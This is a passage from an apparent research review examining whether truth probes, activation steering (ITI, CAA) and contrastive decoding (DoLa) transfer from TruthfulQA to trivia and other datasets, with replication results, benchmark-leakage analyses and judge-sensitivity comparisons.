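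Probes do better when their training data includes the target dataset. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it came close to the dataset-specific probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports the same pattern on different data. Its probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction, but failed on lies told to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. So one direction can work for many datasets, but finding it may require labels from each of them, which someone with only TruthfulQA's labels doesn't have.

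A probe can also work in every domain without reading a single shared feature. If truth lies along the first dimension for history questions and along the second for science, a probe with weights (1, 1) reads both. Azizian and colleagues interpret their result this way, because summing the separately trained probes worked about as well as training on all the data together. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports five mutually orthogonal directions, each accurate in all the domains it was trained on. If every domain had just one feature of its own, only one such direction could exist.

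They also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still did well in their own domain but fell towards chance in others. They conclude that the activations contain both general and domain-specific directions, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture. This explains both camps' results better than either camp's position does. It would also explain why a probe trained on TruthfulQA can do very well there and still retain a little accuracy on Natural Questions.

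**Answer format.** Probes trained on a model's own answers may partly detect how hard the question is, because the model mostly answers easy questions correctly. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. TruthfulQA supplies both true and false answers to each question, so a probe gains little from detecting difficulty. A direction learned from one kind of dataset could therefore fail on the other even if the model represented truth the same way in both.

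The kind of error may matter too. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in those answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for detecting questions on which the model would give many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Common misconceptions are presumably errors of the second type. A trivia direction may mostly capture uncertainty, which would be little use against a myth that the model states confidently.

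Marks and Tegmark avoid these complications by excluding question answering. Under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Their success with plain statements is therefore only indirect evidence about TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. This explanation is plausible, but no published comparison appears to have tested it by holding the questions fixed and varying only the format.

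A probe that reads too early a layer can be nearly perfect on its own dataset but rank statements in a closely related one backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this for simple factual statements and the same statements with "not" added. Probes trained on the plain statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near zero. In the middle layers, they ranked both kinds correctly.

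Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B and suggest that the early layers may represent how closely two words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are, instead of truth. Statements that link closely associated words tend to be true, but their negations tend to be false. Probes generalised better when trained on statements and their negations together, which is consistent with this explanation because association would not predict the labels in the combined data.

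However, layer choice is unlikely to explain the failure on trivia. ITI's best heads were already in the middle layers in IBM's run. Liu and colleagues searched every head for the ones that worked best on TruthfulQA, and the probe still transferred poorly. Choosing heads by their accuracy on a second dataset would be better, and would require only labels for tuning.

### Reading a feature and changing an answer

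Later layers may not use the feature that a probe detects, so Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions could change a model's answers. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", asked whether it was true, and shifted the activations at the end of the statement along each probe's direction. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

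| Source of the direction | Method | False judged true | True judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | Classifier weights | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their countries | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

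The two directions from the city statements were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, but steering with one had roughly five times the effect of steering with the other. This matches ITI's weak results with classifier weights on TruthfulQA. Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but cut the effect of steering by more than half in one column and by a third in the other. A direction that transfers better in a probing study can therefore work worse for steering. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

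The direction in the last row of the table comes from text with no facts in it, and as a probe it classifies true statements poorly on many datasets. It steered well in a test on Spanish translations, but it was also accurate as a probe on that dataset, where true statements are nearly always the more probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). The result is therefore consistent with the view that poor accuracy on a dataset counts against steering there.

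Poor probe accuracy on a new dataset counts against steering there, because there is then no evidence from the labels that the shift moves activations towards the dataset's true answers. Any gain from steering would have to come from something else, such as a change in how often the model declines to answer. If the measure is accuracy, a misplaced cut-off should be ruled out first, since it can lower the score even when the direction separates true statements from false ones.

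General directions may be especially likely to detect truth well but steer badly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the general direction steered less well than most domain-specific ones and slightly lowered performance. The team suggests that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce its answers. A general direction would also steer poorly if it were a sum of separate features, since only part of the shift would be relevant to any one question. Collecting more varied labels may thus improve a lie detector without improving the direction used for ITI.

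Labels can also improve answers without steering. Orgad and colleagues had the model generate 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained on the same dataset to pick the best. Accuracy rose on TriviaQA, and the gain was 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model usually got a question wrong but sometimes got it right. This shows that a model can encode which answer is right and still usually write a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, and generating 30 answers per question would take a lot of compute in everyday use.

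These results matter much less for contrastive decoding, because DoLa doesn't carry a direction from one dataset to another. It would work equally well whether or not TruthfulQA and TriviaQA shared a direction, provided that the later layers raised the probability of right answers on both, which probes don't test. The baseline used by Orgad and colleagues is more relevant. It shows that, without any truth labels, a model's output scores carry some information about correctness on several datasets, but it doesn't show that subtracting an early layer's prediction would make that information more useful.

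## Replications and controlled tests on newer models

DoLa's large gains are on the first LLaMA models, and ITI's are mostly on LLaMA-7B and chat models built on it. Other researchers have since tested contrastive decoding and steering on newer models, some with stricter controls. Most of these tests use TruthfulQA, so they are better evidence of whether the original gains hold up than of whether they carry over to trivia questions.

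### DoLa on ten models

*Steering off Course* tests DoLa on ten models from seven families, with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. All ten appear to be base models. The benchmarks are TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and the news part of FACTOR. The paper also tests two other steering methods on up to 36 models.

For each model, the team tested four groups of early layers, then six plausibility thresholds with the best group. They report the setting with the highest MC1 or FACTOR accuracy. Because they chose it using the same questions they evaluate on, the results should overstate DoLa's accuracy.

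| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
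| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B improved on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR. On the other eight models, TruthfulQA MC1 scores stayed level or fell by up to five points, and FACTOR scores changed by at most one point. The team calls DoLa and the two other methods "extremely brittle across models and tasks".

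Some of the baselines are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different ones for three models. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix gives a baseline MC1 of 35.5, which would turn DoLa's loss into a gain of almost two points. But the appendix baselines for MC1, MC2 and MC3 are all identical to DoLa's scores with the lower half of the layers, so this is probably a copying error.

### When the early layer has no guess to subtract

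DoLa works on the "Seattle" example because the early layer already favours the tempting wrong answer. To test whether this happens in practice, the team read a prediction from every layer on TruthfulQA and tracked the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. Both stayed low through the early layers and began to rise at the same layer.

Subtracting an early layer like that gives DoLa no useful contrast. Suppose the final layer gives "Neptune" a probability of 0.40 and "Uranus" 0.30, and the early layer gives each 0.00002. The ratios are 20,000 and 15,000, so "Neptune" still leads by four to three, as it would without DoLa. This would explain why MC2 changed by less than half a point on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo. It may also be why DoLa had almost no effect on Llama 3's recall scores in the DeCoRe paper.

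For those four models, the best setting used no plausibility threshold. Restoring the usual threshold of 0.1 lowered MC1 by 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the search had mostly picked the version of DoLa that changes least.

The layer check covers the dataset as a whole, so individual questions could still behave like the "Seattle" example. The team also couldn't say what makes a model suitable for DoLa. OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, already showed the late, simultaneous rise after 100 billion tokens of training. Gemma 2 9B instead had a top-token probability near 1 in its early layers. The team compared the number of layers, vocabulary size and other design features but found no clear pattern, so someone with a new model has to test DoLa on it.

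### Longer answers and higher scores

*Steering off Course* also offers an explanation for DoLa's high MC2 scores. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. An extra token can't raise an answer's total when the scores are ordinary log-probabilities, which are never above zero, but it can with DoLa's log ratios, which can be positive. If every token contributes 2, a ten-token answer scores 20 and a six-token answer scores 12, regardless of which is true.

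To measure this effect, the team gave ordinary decoding the same bias, without using an early layer or any contrast. They shifted the final layer's raw scores so that all were positive, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax.

| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
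| No contrast, with length bias | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |

Favoring longer answers, with no other signal, gave nearly the same scores as DoLa without the softmax, and slightly higher MC1 scores on all ten models. This works because the true answer is often the longest.

These results also suggest that the −1000 penalty did not cause DoLa's uniform MC2 scores. The LLaMA-7B runs in the table used no threshold, so no token received the penalty. With the softmax, their MC1 and MC2 scores are within 0.2 points of those Chuang and colleagues published for that version, whereas a threshold of 0.1 gives only 25.5 and 44.1. Chuang and colleagues therefore probably used no threshold for these questions either, which makes length the better explanation.

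With the softmax restored, LLaMA-7B still gains 6 points on MC1 and 11 on MC2. The team didn't test written answers on any model.

### What TruthfulQA's answer choices give away

TurnTrout's decision tree had already scored 79.6% on TruthfulQA without the questions, which showed that the answers contain clues to which one is correct. TurnTrout advises against using the original multiple-choice version or HaluEval. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin acknowledged that the original format could inflate scores and released a new one with two answers per question.

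*DISCO* (2025), a paper on another steering method, describes the revised set, which has 791 questions instead of 817, with typos corrected and outdated questions removed. Each question now pairs the best correct answer with a "Best Incorrect Answer". Evans, Chua and Lin recommend this pairing partly because a model given one true answer among several false ones might simply pick the odd one out. They also found that nearly all models scored higher with two options, so the longer lists hadn't clearly helped models in practice.

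The odd-one-out problem matters less for the published DoLa and ITI scores because the model can't compare the answers. MC1 scores each answer separately, as *LoFiT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning selected activations, points out. In newer tests, such as the one in *Truth Neurons* (2025), the model sees both answers, labelled A and B in random order, so it can compare them.

Two options don't remove clues within each answer, however. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the text:

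- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its word count
- the average length of its tokens
- how varied its vocabulary is

Without seeing the questions, the classifier distinguished true from false answers in the two-option version well above chance. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that leaked the most and released a cleaned set on which these features predict the true answer little better than guessing.

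This is a bigger problem for ITI than for DoLa, because negation and hedging can become part of the direction ITI computes from these answers. Recomputing that direction from the cleaned pairs and testing it on TriviaQA would show, with little effort, how much of the transfer problem comes from these clues.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

An average gain from steering can hide many questions on which steering backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive activation addition (CAA). Like ITI, CAA uses a difference of means, but it adds the vector to the running activations after a single layer instead of to selected heads:

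s = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

One study computed steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat from 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. On average, steering shifted the model towards the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions it shifted the model away from that answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. None of the sets tests factual knowledge, so these rates don't apply directly to ITI.

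Their explanation is more relevant to truthfulness. Steering worked best when the differences for individual questions pointed the same way as their average. Suppose one set contains two questions with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another contains two with differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average is (1, 0) in both sets, so the steering vector is the same. Its cosine with each question's difference is 0.98 in the first set but only 0.45 in the second, where most of the difference between a question's two answers is perpendicular to the steering vector.

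Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. In probing tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a difference-of-means vector from TruthfulQA separated true from false answers fairly well on TruthfulQA but hardly at all on TriviaQA. If the pattern Braun and colleagues found also holds across datasets, which they didn't test, steering should be less reliable on TriviaQA. Anyone with pairs of true and false answers from the new domain can measure both properties before steering.

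The team also computed vectors from the same questions with seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can evidently push a model towards the same answer, so a low cosine between the truth directions of TruthfulQA and another dataset doesn't prove that steering will fail to transfer.

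Vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while those computed from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Li and colleagues found that 40 samples were enough for ITI, but their vectors have 128 dimensions per head, while these have 4,096.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives a fuller account of the same experiments and suggests why a vector might fail on new topics. The arrangement of activations may change with the context, different questions may need different steering strengths, and a large shift may produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. Braun doesn't test these hypotheses on new topics.

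Braun also describes earlier work in which steering vectors generalised best when the model already tended to behave as intended. If this also holds for truthfulness, steering would transfer best to questions the model already mostly answers correctly.

### A hallucination direction tested on TruthfulQA

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from other labels to TruthfulQA. The labels came from 900 pairs of answers, where one answer contains made-up information or accepts a false premise and the other gives the facts or rejects the premise. Raj computed CAA vectors for four instruction-tuned models, used separate questions to choose the layer, and then chose the steering strength that had the most effect while lowering scores on MMLU and two other general benchmarks by no more than three points, allowing for sampling error.

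With everything fixed, he steered the models on 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions. Steering away from hallucination raised the probability of the true answer by 9.2 points on Llama 2 7B Chat, 4.2 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 5.1 on Mistral 7B Instruct. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the probability fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Steering towards hallucination lowered it on all four models, as intended.

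So a labelled direction can carry over to a benchmark that supplied none of its labels. This is a fairly easy case, though, because rejecting false premises is much of what TruthfulQA rewards. We can't infer from it whether the direction would help with trivia.

Raj also used a better control than the random direction in the ITI ablation. He scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. In a further control, he kept the labelled pairs but randomly swapped the labels within them. Both kinds of direction had almost no effect on average, but the average is a weak test because a random direction is about equally likely to have a positive or negative effect.

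Comparing the real direction with the best of the random ones is more informative. Across 109 settings and seven behaviours, the real direction beat nearly all of its 20 matched random directions in 84% of cases, and nearly all of the 20 built from shuffled labels in 72%. Correct labels therefore usually mattered, but in over a quarter of the settings some shuffled labels did about as well. These comparisons used the behaviours' own test questions, not TruthfulQA.

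The effect on hallucination didn't extend to written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated hallucination from 0 to 4 in answers to 24 prompts per model. The average rating was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering away from hallucination didn't reduce it. The test is small, and Raj didn't check its ratings against human ones.

Despite the limit on general benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems still fell by an average of ten points across all seven behaviours. He used only 64 problems, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

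### DoLa, CD and ITI in one controlled study

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, by the independent researcher Ao Sun, compares all three methods on the same 100 TruthfulQA questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and another language model judged them.

| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
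| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| CD | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| TRACE-LD, a trained adapter | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. A temperature of 0.3 adds a little randomness to greedy decoding and needs no extra computation, yet it scored higher than DoLa, CD and ITI. CD produced far more true answers but fewer informative ones. TRACE-LD is a small network that adjusts token scores, and self-critique has the model review and rewrite its own answer.

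Sun designed the study around six controls:

- Methods that need training use 512 examples from HaluEval, so they can't memorise TruthfulQA's questions.
- Two judge models rate the answers, with different prompts, in case one judge favours a certain style.
- Changes to the temperature, and to a similar sampling setting, show how much one can gain without a special method.
- Comparisons among answers of similar length, and among answers that aren't refusals, check whether a gain comes only from a change in style.
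- Confidence intervals, from repeatedly resampling the questions, show how much of a difference could be chance.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds measure the noise, which was about 1.3 points either way.

Most published results from these controls are for TRACE-LD. DoLa, CD and ITI have scores from only one judge, without confidence intervals or checks for length and refusals. According to the abstract, no token-level method improved significantly on the full set of 817 TruthfulQA questions, but the full-scale table includes only one trained method, TRACE-LD.

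A sample of 100 questions is too small to distinguish scores of 56 and 59. On the full set, TRACE-LD changed the verdict on 160 questions, about a fifth of the total, with 72 gains and 88 losses. If DoLa also changed a fifth of the verdicts, about 20 out of 100, its difference from greedy decoding would have a standard error of √20, or 4.5 points, and a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +8.

DoLa's true effect on this model could therefore be a gain of several points or a loss, but the result makes a gain of 12 to 17 points, as on the original LLaMA models, unlikely. The paper gives 4.8 points as the smallest reliably detectable effect for both 817 questions and 200. By the same calculation, that figure fits 817 questions, but the smallest detectable effect should be about 9 points for 200 questions and about 12 or 13 for 100.

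Sun had to reimplement DoLa and ITI because the official code doesn't support Llama 3, and a mistake or an unsuitable setting could have weakened either method. Sun ran ITI at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while the original used 15. If ITI followed the rule for trained methods, its direction also came from HaluEval, so its score tests transfer from HaluEval rather than from TruthfulQA's labels.

CD scores 57 in the table, at a contrast strength of 0.5. In the text, its score falls from 66 to 40 as the strength rises from 0.1 to 2.0, which is consistent with the table. The score at 0.1 is seven points above greedy decoding and five above temperature 0.3. If both experiments used the same questions and judge, the claim that no earlier method beat the temperature baseline is wrong for CD. With only 100 questions, though, a seven-point gain would be within the noise.

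### Overlap and judges

Sun reports that training the adapter on TruthfulQA data that included 27% of the test questions raised its score by 7.5 points, while training it on data from elsewhere raised the score by 1.0 point. He concludes that overlap between training and test questions can inflate gains about sixfold.

A second experiment in the same paper contradicts this. The adapter scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding with 27% overlap, and 1.5 points above it with no overlap. The same amount of overlap can't explain both a gain of 7.5 points and a loss of 1.5. The 7.5-point gain came from a looser procedure with a single judge and no simple baselines, so the judge or the choice of questions may have caused it. The second experiment apparently used 200 questions, and with that many, a 1.5-point difference is well within chance.

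Overlap is still a reasonable concern for ITI, including for its large TruthfulQA gain in the DeCoRe paper, but we can't tell from Sun's figures how much overlap adds to ITI's gains. A cleaner test would train one model on part of TruthfulQA and compare its gains on those questions with its gains on the rest.

The evidence on judges is clearer. They rated the same two sets of answers very differently:

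| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

Rewording the judge's instructions raised the baseline by 24 points, although the paper's text reports the effect as 7. Changing the judge turned a small gain into a large loss. The ranking of DoLa, CD and ITI is based only on the default prompt, and another judge might well reverse it. Exact match on trivia questions doesn't depend on a judge, which is another reason to prefer it for measuring transfer.

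### Asking the model to reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason before it answers. It needs no truth labels, and because it changes only the prompt, it also works on models whose activations are out of reach. Sun tested it on two instruction-tuned models:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy decoding | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | |
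| TruthfulQA | 61.1 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| HaluEval | 36.6 | 56.0 | +19.4 |
| TriviaQA | 75.6 | 81.2 | +5.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 76.1 | 75.5 | −0.6 |
| HaluEval | 39.0 | 68.5 | +29.5 |
| TriviaQA | 62.8 | 78.8 | +16.0 |

The TriviaQA gains are 28 and 80 more correct answers out of 500, which is probably too many to be due to chance. They are also much larger than any gain from DoLa or ITI when models wrote their own answers to trivia questions. However, the experiment on TriviaQA and HaluEval didn't include DoLa, CD or ITI, so it doesn't compare the methods directly.

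Sun's scoring is also unclear. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 75.6% on TriviaQA with greedy decoding in Sun's tests, but only 56.6% exact match in the tests by Gema and colleagues. If Sun's scoring accepts the right name anywhere in the response, a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to mention it. Scoring only the final answer would show whether this affected the results.

Chain of thought's 12-point gain on TruthfulQA is less certain, because it comes from a test on 200 questions. Self-critique gained 12.5 points in that test but only 3.1 points on all 817 questions, and both gains amount to about 25 questions. If the 200 were part of the 817 and the judging was the same, self-critique gained nothing on the other 617. Chain of thought's gain could also shrink on the full set.

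To check whether longer answers explain the gain, Sun asked the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences. It scored 75% with responses less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. Longer answers therefore don't explain the gain, but brevity may have helped, since a short answer makes fewer claims that could be false. A useful control would ask for one or two sentences without any reasoning.

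### Less left to correct

The higher starting scores of newer models also limit what any method can gain. If a method corrects a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share g of the right ones, and the model starts with a share p right, then:

change in score = f(1 − p) − g p

If a method corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (f) and makes 5% of its right answers wrong (g), a model that starts at 25% accuracy gains about 14 points. One that starts at 61%, like Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Sun's study, gains about 5 points, and one that starts at 76%, like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gains 1. Above 80%, the same method lowers the score. Detecting a gain a third as large takes about nine times as many questions.

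In practice, f probably falls too. As Sun suggests, instruction tuning may already have corrected the errors that a small push could fix, leaving errors on questions that need reasoning or facts the model never learned.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain. OLMo 7B started with almost the same MC1 as LLaMA-7B, but DoLa didn't raise its score. On HaluEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got only 36.6% right on its own, and TRACE-LD lowered that by 5.8 points, even though TRACE-LD's training examples came from HaluEval. Chain of thought raised the HaluEval score by 19.4 points, so the model could have corrected many of its errors.
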